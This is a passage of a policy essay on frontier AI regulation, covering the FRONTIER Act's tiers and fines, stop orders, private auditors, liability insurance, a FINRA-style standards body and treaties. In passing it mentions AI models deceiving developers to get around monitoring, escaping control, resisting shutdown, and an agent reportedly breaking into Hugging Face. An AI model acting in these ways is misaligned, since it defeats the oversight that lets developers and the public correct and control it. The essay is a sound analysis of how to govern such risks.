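|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new or substantially changed model; incident reports within 72 hours |
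| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A public safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Ongoing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses for this purpose |

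Because the second column joins its conditions with "and", a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or let in an auditor, and if it never deployed its models, it wouldn't have to publish reports on them either. This gap matters because a company that thought it was close to self-improving AI might well prefer to keep its models for internal use.

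Anthropic's June framework is better on this point because heavy spending alone would be enough to bring a developer of very large models under the rules. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would apply to such a developer once its yearly AI revenue passes $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research passes $1 billion.

The compute threshold may also become outdated. It counts all the computing that goes into a model, including later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting the training into stages. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and a dangerous model might one day need fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds, but lowering them would take another act of Congress.

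An industry body could copy all these definitions and might even improve on them, but a company that didn't like its tier could leave. To avoid the law, the company would have to move its business elsewhere or stay below the thresholds.

### What the developers must do

A large developer's core duty is to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must set out the risk thresholds the developer uses, how it tests models against them, and how it decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally. It must also cover how the developer secures model weights and responds to incidents.

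This resembles the frameworks that frontier developers already publish voluntarily, but developers would have less freedom to change or break them. Anthropic could redefine a "highly capable model" in July without asking anyone outside the company. Under the bill, it could still revise its framework, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The framework would also have to meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, and breaking it would be illegal even if the company had good commercial reasons.

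The bill has two kinds of outside check. An auditor visits every large developer once a year to check whether it has followed its own framework. An independent verification organisation assesses each very large developer continuously, reports at least every six months, and must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it, but should fail the assessment.

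The bill defines "good enough" mitigation as enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

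This is a cost-benefit test, and it could permit a lot of risk. Suppose a developer expects its model to produce $50 billion of benefits, and the model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. Many people would not accept that risk, especially if most of the benefits went to others. Developers also tend to expect large benefits.

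Private experts would do most of the technical work under this bill. Applicants for a verification licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and developers would have to draw on widely accepted industry practice. The government would approve the methods and make it an offence for a very large developer not to have an assessor. The bill would also give assessors near-total immunity from lawsuits over disasters involving the models they assessed, a protection only a legislature could grant.

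### How anyone finds out

A regulator would learn of most problems from developers. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Such incidents include stolen model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model that materially increases catastrophic risk by deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.

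The assessor matters because self-reporting works badly when the developer has something to hide. Very large developers must give the assessor timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. If the assessor determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours start only when the assessor reaches that conclusion, so a cautious assessor could spend weeks deciding whether a risk was imminent. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a supplemental report within seven days of the assessor deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

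Companies can already invite evaluators in, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to. A legal right of access is most useful after evaluators find something embarrassing, when a company may want to shut them out. Under the bill, a very large developer that did so would face a fine of up to $1 million a day and a court order to let them back in.

Employees often know about problems before anyone else. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical commentary on the bill, points out that the bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially but does not protect employees who do so from losing their jobs. The June draft included such protections, and SB 53 does too, so this seems easy to fix.

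The definition of an incident can matter as much as the duty to report it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Read literally, it might not have covered the breach that prompted it, because that breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act does cover incidents from internal use.

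### What a fine has to achieve

In the prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B, going fast was worth 1 more than being careful, whatever the rival did. Suppose the law now imposes a fine of F for going fast, and a company that does so has a probability p of actually paying it. The expected fine is pF, so being careful is the better choice once pF is greater than 1. If half of all violations lead to a fine, F must be more than 2, and if only one in ten does, F must be more than 10.

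A smaller fine can still help in the assurance game, where A wants to be careful as long as B probably will be. Let q be the chance that B is careful. Being careful is worth 3q to A, and going fast without a fine is worth 1 + 1.5q, so A needs q to be above two-thirds to choose care. An expected fine of 0.5 reduces the value of going fast to 0.5 + 1.5q, which lowers the threshold to one-third. The 66 per cent chance that four fairly reliable rivals would all be careful, which was just too low without the fine, is well above this new threshold.

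The units in the game are arbitrary, so real fines need to be compared with what companies stand to gain. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July, or about $178 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would take 0.56 per cent of that. The fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would take 5.6 per cent.

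It is better to compare the fine with the extra revenue a company earns by breaking the rule, because most of its revenue would come in either way. Suppose a company of this size skips a required step and releases a model 30 days early, which raises its revenue by 10 per cent for those 30 days. It gains about $534 million before costs. A single violation lasting 30 days would cost it at most $30 million under the FRONTIER Act. Even if the company was certain to be caught, prosecutors would need to prove 18 separate violations, each lasting the whole month, to cancel the gain. If it had a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the fine would need to be more than $1.07 billion to outweigh the gain on average.

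Under SB 53, one violation would cost at most $1 million in total. The European maximum would be $1.95 billion, which is 3 per cent of $65 billion. A fine of this size would deter the early release if the chance of paying it was above about 27 per cent. But the Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, and companies may expect it not to.

If a court finds that a company lied about safety, the company may be fined and may also lose customers, staff and government contracts, and people it has harmed may sue. For a well-known developer with a lot to lose, a small fine and a public judgment may be enough to make it file its reports on time.

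Fines are unlikely to be enough when the expected gain is very large. A developer that expects the first self-improving AI to be worth trillions of dollars won't give it up to avoid a fine of $1 million a day, or even $1.95 billion. Raising the fine helps only up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a disaster would bankrupt the developer anyway, the threat of a fine afterwards adds no deterrent, and the fine couldn't compensate the people killed.

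In the game, an order to stop removes the choice of going fast, however large the payoff would have been. The regulator doesn't need to estimate how much the company would gain, which the company knows much better than the regulator does. An order can also be issued before any harm occurs.

A fine of $10 million a day still needs something to back it up, since a company earning $178 million a day could treat it as a cost of business. The FRONTIER Act therefore lets the Attorney General go to court, and the court must order compliance if someone has violated an emergency order or is about to. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs others to, also faces up to ten years in prison. That may deter executives who would be willing to spend shareholders' money on a fine.

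### Who can order a stop

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless the order provides otherwise, later models that the developer trains largely on the original model's outputs. It can apply to any frontier developer, so this part of the law would cover the laboratory with large spending and no revenue.

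The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, but the Secretary can skip this step if the risk is too imminent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has 10 days to apply for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. The order lasts at most 45 days.

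For a longer period, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding of the facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order normally stays in force during the case. The court can overturn it only on limited grounds, such as if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

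Courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final one, unless the developer brings a constitutional claim. If the Secretary stops a model for 45 days and then lets the order expire, no court will decide whether the evidence was good enough. Those 45 days are slightly longer than the six weeks by which Anthropic delayed its next training run, and they could be very expensive for a company if the order stopped its main product. The Secretary, or someone the Secretary appoints, also decides the outcome of the hearing. But the Secretary can't issue the same order again without materially different facts.

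The bill also limits the executive branch's power. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. If the Commerce Department cited that risk in another letter like the one that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic could ignore the letter and go to court. This would address part of Cato's complaint that the government can punish an AI company without predetermined rules, though an official could still give a different reason for a restriction.

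Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts summarise it, only the Commerce Department could act against a dangerous model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The judge would need to see a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

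Requiring a judge need not make the process too slow, because judges can act within days, or even hours in an emergency. The requirement would make it harder for a minister to stop a model for political reasons. It might also make it harder to stop a model when the evidence is worrying but incomplete, which is when a quick order would be most useful. Anthropic's argument for a judge may be right, but the company has an obvious interest, both because such orders would apply to it and because it received the June letter.

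The draft bill's stopping power doesn't cover automated research, one of the four risks listed in Amodei's June essay. The omission is strange because his November essay called for measures against recursive self-improvement.

Safety rules also differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Under aircraft certification, which Amodei uses as a comparison, an airline can't fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has approved it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a developer can release a model unless the Secretary steps in. Amodei's proposal is somewhere in between, since testing would be mandatory but the government would still have to act to block or reverse a release. This difference matters a great deal if the regulator is short of staff, as new regulators often are, because developers might be able to release models before it has reviewed the test results.

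The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop AI systems. Broadband Breakfast reports that companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Requiring companies to keep this ability would be a sensible addition to any of these proposals, since an order to stop a system is useless if nobody can stop it.

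In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. These restrictions would apply without anyone having to show that a particular model was dangerous.

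This avoids acting too late, but it makes the definition very important. The criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to break into secured systems, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. Amodei wrote in June that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, so existing models arguably meet the first criterion. Hugging Face would probably say that they meet the second. If one criterion were enough, the ban would cover models that companies already sell, but requiring all of them might exempt a very dangerous model because it doesn't resist being shut down.

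### The case against binding rules

Industry groups argue that rules cost too much, particularly when each state writes its own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Complying with them all is a real burden for a company that sells AI tools across the country.

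But the estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for working out what safety rules would cost a handful of frontier developers. A company enters the top tier of the FRONTIER Act only after spending $10 billion on AI development in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If its assessors and compliance staff cost $50 million a year, which is only a guess, they would add about 1.5 per cent to that spending. A rule that often delayed releases could cost far more than one that required reports, because a month was worth $534 million in the example of the model released 30 days early.

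Others worry that the rules will protect the companies that are already ahead. The American Conservative made this argument against Amodei's pacing plan, and Chesterman suspected in 2023 that large companies were asking for regulation partly for this reason. A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. The same $50 million would be 15 per cent of the average annual budget of a company that had spent $1 billion over three years.

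The tiers are a reasonable answer to this, because that smaller company would need only the yearly audit, not the continuous assessment. Developers that train no model above 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill. Some rules could even favour challengers. If the leading developer had to wait 60 to 90 days before using its best model for research, a rival without such a model would have time to catch up. An approval system in which officials decide whose model is released first is more worrying, since large companies have more lobbyists. Amodei himself wants any power to block models to include protection against political favouritism.

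It is too early to tell whether these particular rules have kept anyone out of the market or prevented any accidents. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, the Commission has been able to enforce the European rules for only four months, and RAISE has not yet taken effect.

Another objection is that lawmakers will write rules before they understand the risks. Amodei, who now favours regulation, makes this case well. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He thought a law written in advance in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless compliance work and missed the most important dangers. He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

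The dilemma is also a reason not to wait for complete information, since a law passed only after a major incident comes too late to prevent it. Amodei thinks the evidence changed in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose serious cybersecurity risks, and he expects biological risks may soon follow. Sceptics can reply that, as Baker Botts observe, none of the incidents leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

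Legislators can also write rules that change as people learn more. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly review of the minimum standards for safety frameworks, and an assessor can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete. These provisions make the law less likely to lock in the tests of 2026, though they don't guarantee that better tests will exist.

A Secretary of Commerce could get test results as ambiguous as Anthropic's for biological weapons, and would have to decide whether they amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk. Waiting for a laboratory trial might not help, since the developer could release a more powerful model before the trial ended.

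## How far private auditors, insurers and industry bodies can replace a regulator

Even under the FRONTIER Act, private assessors would do most of the technical work, so a sceptic might ask why they need a regulator to back them. Private bodies already police American stockbrokers, nuclear utilities and chemical companies. Some have worked much better than others, and a lot depends on what a company loses by ignoring them.

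### Brokers, reactors and chemical plants

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises American securities brokers. It writes rules of conduct, tests people who want to sell securities, inspects firms, and fines or bars those who break the rules. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes it as private and industry-funded, so it seems to show that an industry can regulate itself.

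Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, a private body, so a firm that leaves loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, can overturn FINRA's penalties and must approve its rules, as the law professor Andrew Tuch stresses in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026). In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the court thought a private body probably couldn't put a company out of business on its own authority.

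American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, visit and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives hear them in front of their peers, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

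*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains why the utilities put up with this. An accident at any plant would turn the public and the government against all of them, so each had a selfish interest in its neighbours' safety. Frontier AI developers are also few and share a reputation. But most utilities then had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by helping one another run their plants better, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers.

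INPO still needed a regulator at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. It had criticised the plant for years without getting enough change, and it had no power to shut it down. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the top executives soon left.

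The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, had much weaker enforcement. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its early years the programme had no compulsory outside inspections and no explicit penalties for members that broke the codes.

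King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and compared members with other chemical companies. They measured each facility's toxic emissions relative to the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more by this measure were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

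King and Lenox's study wasn't an experiment, so something else about the members may have slowed them down. But dirty plants usually have more cheap ways to cut pollution, so one might have expected members to improve faster. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

Later work is more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, by the same economists, found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per hundred plants. This makes sense if companies respond to their own losses, because an explosion damages the company's plant, while pollution mostly affects the neighbours. AI companies may likewise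 do better at preventing the theft of their models than harm to outsiders.

King and Lenox could check the industry's claims of progress only because a 1986 federal law requires plants to report their toxic emissions. Without that law, the public would have had to rely on the companies' own accounts.

### Making developers pay for harm

Lawsuits and insurance could give developers a reason to avoid harming outsiders, even if no official has to approve their models. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and disrupted treatment, the hospital and the injured patients could sue the developer. In a negligence case, they would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, they wouldn't have to prove carelessness but would still have to show that the agent caused the harm.

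A developer that expects to be sued for damage it causes will want insurance. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, and an insurer might charge $12 million to cover its costs and profit. If better monitoring halves the risk, the premium should fall to about $6 million, so the developer gains even if the monitoring costs $3 million. The insurer also has a good reason to inspect the developer, since it will pay for any disaster it fails to foresee.

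Pricing insurance by risk works well for cars because insurers have records of millions of accidents. They have no such records for catastrophes involving frontier models. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge both the same premium or refuse to cover either, so insurance gives neither developer a reason to be careful.

Like fines, liability deters too little when the harm exceeds what the company is worth, and even a perfectly informed insurer can't fix that. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million. A safeguard that halves the risk for $200 million would prevent $500 million in expected damage but save the developer only $50 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

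A government can make developers insure against more damage than they could pay for themselves, but only up to what insurers can pay. American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if an accident exceeds that cover. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law leaves the response to any further damage to Congress. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than ten times the American total.

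Liability also needs someone who can sue. If a disaster killed everyone, there would be no claimants and no court, so a developer concerned only with liability could ignore that risk. Liability can also fail after a smaller disaster. If an attacker used several models to design a weapon, the victims' families might never be able to prove which one made the attack possible.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests a partial fix. When a developer causes a small accident, the court could add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the same conduct might have caused. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer ignores $900 million of expected damage a year. If the same carelessness also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, adding $9 billion in punitive damages to each such accident would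 make the developer take the missing $900 million into account.

The idea is clever, but that award would be 90 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The scheme also depends on small accidents happening before a catastrophic one, and on judges estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

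Liability is better seen as a form of state action than as an alternative to it. Courts decide who must pay, can force a company to hand over its documents, and can seize its assets if it refuses to pay. Only a legislature can require a developer to buy insurance it doesn't want. In the executive branch, a federal task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

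### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Even if the state must stay involved, it might leave the daily work of regulation to private regulators. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license regulators that can achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would take away the licences of those that failed.

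Developers might choose whichever private regulator is most lenient, so the scheme depends on the government noticing which regulators are bad. That is feasible for common accidents but very hard for catastrophes. Suppose a good regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a bad one's have a 5 per cent chance. After five years, the good regulator has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, but the bad one still has a 77 per cent chance. The government would therefore need its own experts to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results.

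Independent verification organisations are a more modest version of the idea, because they assess developers without making the rules, but they share the problem of who pays. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares evaluators funded by the developers they assess to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid those agencies to rate the securities they issued, and the agencies gave high ratings to a lot of bad debt.

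An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this conflict of interest is serious but fixable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied private auditors who measured factory pollution. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

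The researchers changed several things together, so it's hard to tell which change mattered most. But Gujarat already required these audits by law, so a factory that disliked its new auditor couldn't go without one.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria and application requirements for verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must propose their own benchmarks and methods. A developer may pay its assessor at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the assessor must be free of the developer's control. Assessors must also report relevant changes in their funding each year, and the agency must create a procedure for suspending or removing bad assessors.

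California's law on assessing AI safety risks doesn't require any developer to hire an assessor. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The main incentive to hire one is that if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence, although it doesn't settle the case. That gives developers a reason to want a favourable audit, but not necessarily a strict one.

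Legislators had considered giving the state a larger role. An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. Under the final law, there is no commission, and the agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

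AB 1405 regulates the auditors more firmly. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without joining a state register. An auditor can't take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and can't negotiate for employment with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. Dropping that ban was probably a mistake, because an auditor who hopes to work for the company soon after the audit has a reason to be lenient. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer them to the state's Attorney General.

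Even an honest assessor can evaluate only what it has access to. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. SB 813 gives assessors no right of access, so they must negotiate for it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to provide access.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest covering funding and access in the same multi-year agreement, so that a developer can't quietly withdraw either. They would also keep industry money out of the process of defining "safe" and let developers pay for shared testing equipment instead.

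| Proposal | Who approves the assessor | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The government, by licence | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer | Depends on the rules that the government and the private regulator set |
| SB 813 | California's Government Operations Agency | The developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer, at market rates that don't depend on the result | Whatever the developer agrees to |
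| Nguyen and colleagues | A new oversight body, whose design they leave partly open | Not the developer alone; they want public-interest institutions to run evaluations | Neutral funders for the standards, developers for shared testing equipment | Released and internal models, under multi-year agreements |

### A FINRA for AI

Developers have also proposed sharing a single assessor. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis published in July 2026 while he ran Google DeepMind, calls for an American standards body modeled on FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of its money, because testing at this scale needs expensive staff and a lot of compute.

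The body would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model above certain scores as a frontier model. This would track models' abilities better than a threshold of 10^26 operations does, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules cover it. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangers such as cyberattack, biological weapons and deception, perhaps updating its tests every quarter. It would eventually write secret tests, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

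Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts Hassabis's idea with Amodei's plan, under which a federal agency could block a release from the first day. Fortune (2026) calls Hassabis's idea politically astute, because the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected a licensing regime and might accept something voluntary. That may well be right, but FINRA works because brokers have to join, so the voluntary stage would lack the most important part of the model. A developer in a hurry could skip the review and gain up to 30 days on more careful competitors.

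Relying on industry money is also riskier in AI than in finance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can displease any one of them without risking much of its funding. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each could threaten to withdraw a fifth of its budget. A compulsory levy would solve this, but imposing one requires a law.

Smaller companies worry that the largest would control the body. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a cartel under the guise of safety. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and seats for outsiders on the board might help. But he also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if necessary, which raises the antitrust problem again. Le360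 reports that, for this reason, even a body set up on the industry's own initiative would need a law.

The government came close to providing some backing. In July, *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Officials later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By late September the companies were reportedly planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

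There is a decent argument for keeping such a body separate from the government, because a president can't easily pressure one whose staff he doesn't appoint. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. After the June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, political pressure is a real concern.

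A private body stays independent of the White House only if it doesn't use the government's power, but without that power it depends on its members' goodwill. FINRA's arrangement is a compromise in which a private body acts first and a public one can overrule it. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws a similar lesson from finance and argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

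### Which jobs the state can hand over

Testing is the easiest job to delegate. Private laboratories can pay higher salaries than a ministry and can change their methods without waiting for new legislation. Inspection can also be private, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows, provided the inspectors have the access they need and don't depend on favorable reports to win their next contract.

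The state can delegate most of the work of writing standards. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, who suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization to define what an AI audit should measure. Engineers can say how to measure the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, but how large a chance the public should have to accept is a political question. A standards body that mostly represents developers is poorly suited to deciding it.

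Compulsion is much harder to replace, though private actors can supply some of it. Insurers could refuse to cover developers without a good assessment, and large customers such as banks could refuse to buy from them. If enough did so, a developer that sold its models would find it very costly to go without a good assessment. But this pressure would have little effect on a well-funded developer that kept its most dangerous model for internal use, since it would have few customers to lose.

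Licensing assessors also stays with the state, because if developers decided which assessors counted, a developer that failed a test could set up a more lenient assessor. The state then has to supervise the assessors it licenses, which costs money even if companies pay for every test. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the House's June draft would have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, partly to build and oversee the auditing programme.

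Private bodies can impose sanctions, but the serious ones need public authority. An association can expel a member, but that matters only if membership is valuable. FINRA can end a broker's career because the law makes registration a condition of the job. An AI standards body could embarrass a developer by publishing a bad result, but if the developer carried on anyway, someone would have to go to court to stop it.

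## Why agreements between countries need governments

An American court could stop a developer in San Francisco, but could do very little about one in Hangzhou that has no staff, servers or customers in the United States. National laws have some reach abroad. The European AI Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. But a developer could avoid both by training on Chinese chips and keeping its model for use at home. President Trump acknowledged in November that if American companies don't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

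Countries can therefore end up in the same race as companies. If A and B in the earlier game are the United States and China, each may go fast because it expects the other to, even if it would prefer that both be careful. Within a country, a legislature can change the payoffs by fining any company that goes fast. No legislature has that power over both the United States and China, so a rule for both has to come from an agreement between them.

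### What makes a treaty binding

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains most of the rules on treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Under Article 6, every state can make treaties. Article 26 makes a treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to carry it out in good faith. A treaty doesn't bind a state that never consented to it, which is a serious weakness if that state is the one other states are worried about. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law, which comes from the consistent practice of states.

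A contract between a company and a foreign government is not a treaty. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain tried to sue Iran at the International Court of Justice over a concession that Iran had granted to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1933. Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments. The court called it a contract between a government and a foreign company, and ruled in 1952 that it could not hear the case.

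Treaties usually apply to companies through domestic law. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a ratified treaty can bind the country internationally but be unenforceable in American courts until Congress passes a law. Presidents also make binding agreements without the Senate, but without a statute they would struggle to make an unwilling developer comply. An AI treaty would therefore need something like the FRONTIER Act in every member country.

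Suppose that an American and a Chinese developer agreed, without a treaty between their governments, that whichever trained a model above some limit would pay the other $10 billion. If they disagreed about whether one of them owed the money, private arbitrators could decide. Courts in more than 170 countries would normally enforce that decision, but only because their governments joined a treaty that requires it, the New York Convention of 1958. A court can refuse if enforcement would violate its country's public policy, and enforcing an agreement between competitors to restrict output might well do so. Even an enforceable contract would leave every other developer free to train models above the limit. Either government could also build such a model itself, or order its company to break the contract.

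Treaties bind less strongly than domestic laws because no police force can make a large country comply. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects that if members of an agreement can't physically halt one another's training, their main reason to comply would be the damage to their reputation if they cheated. Other countries could also impose sanctions or stop complying themselves.

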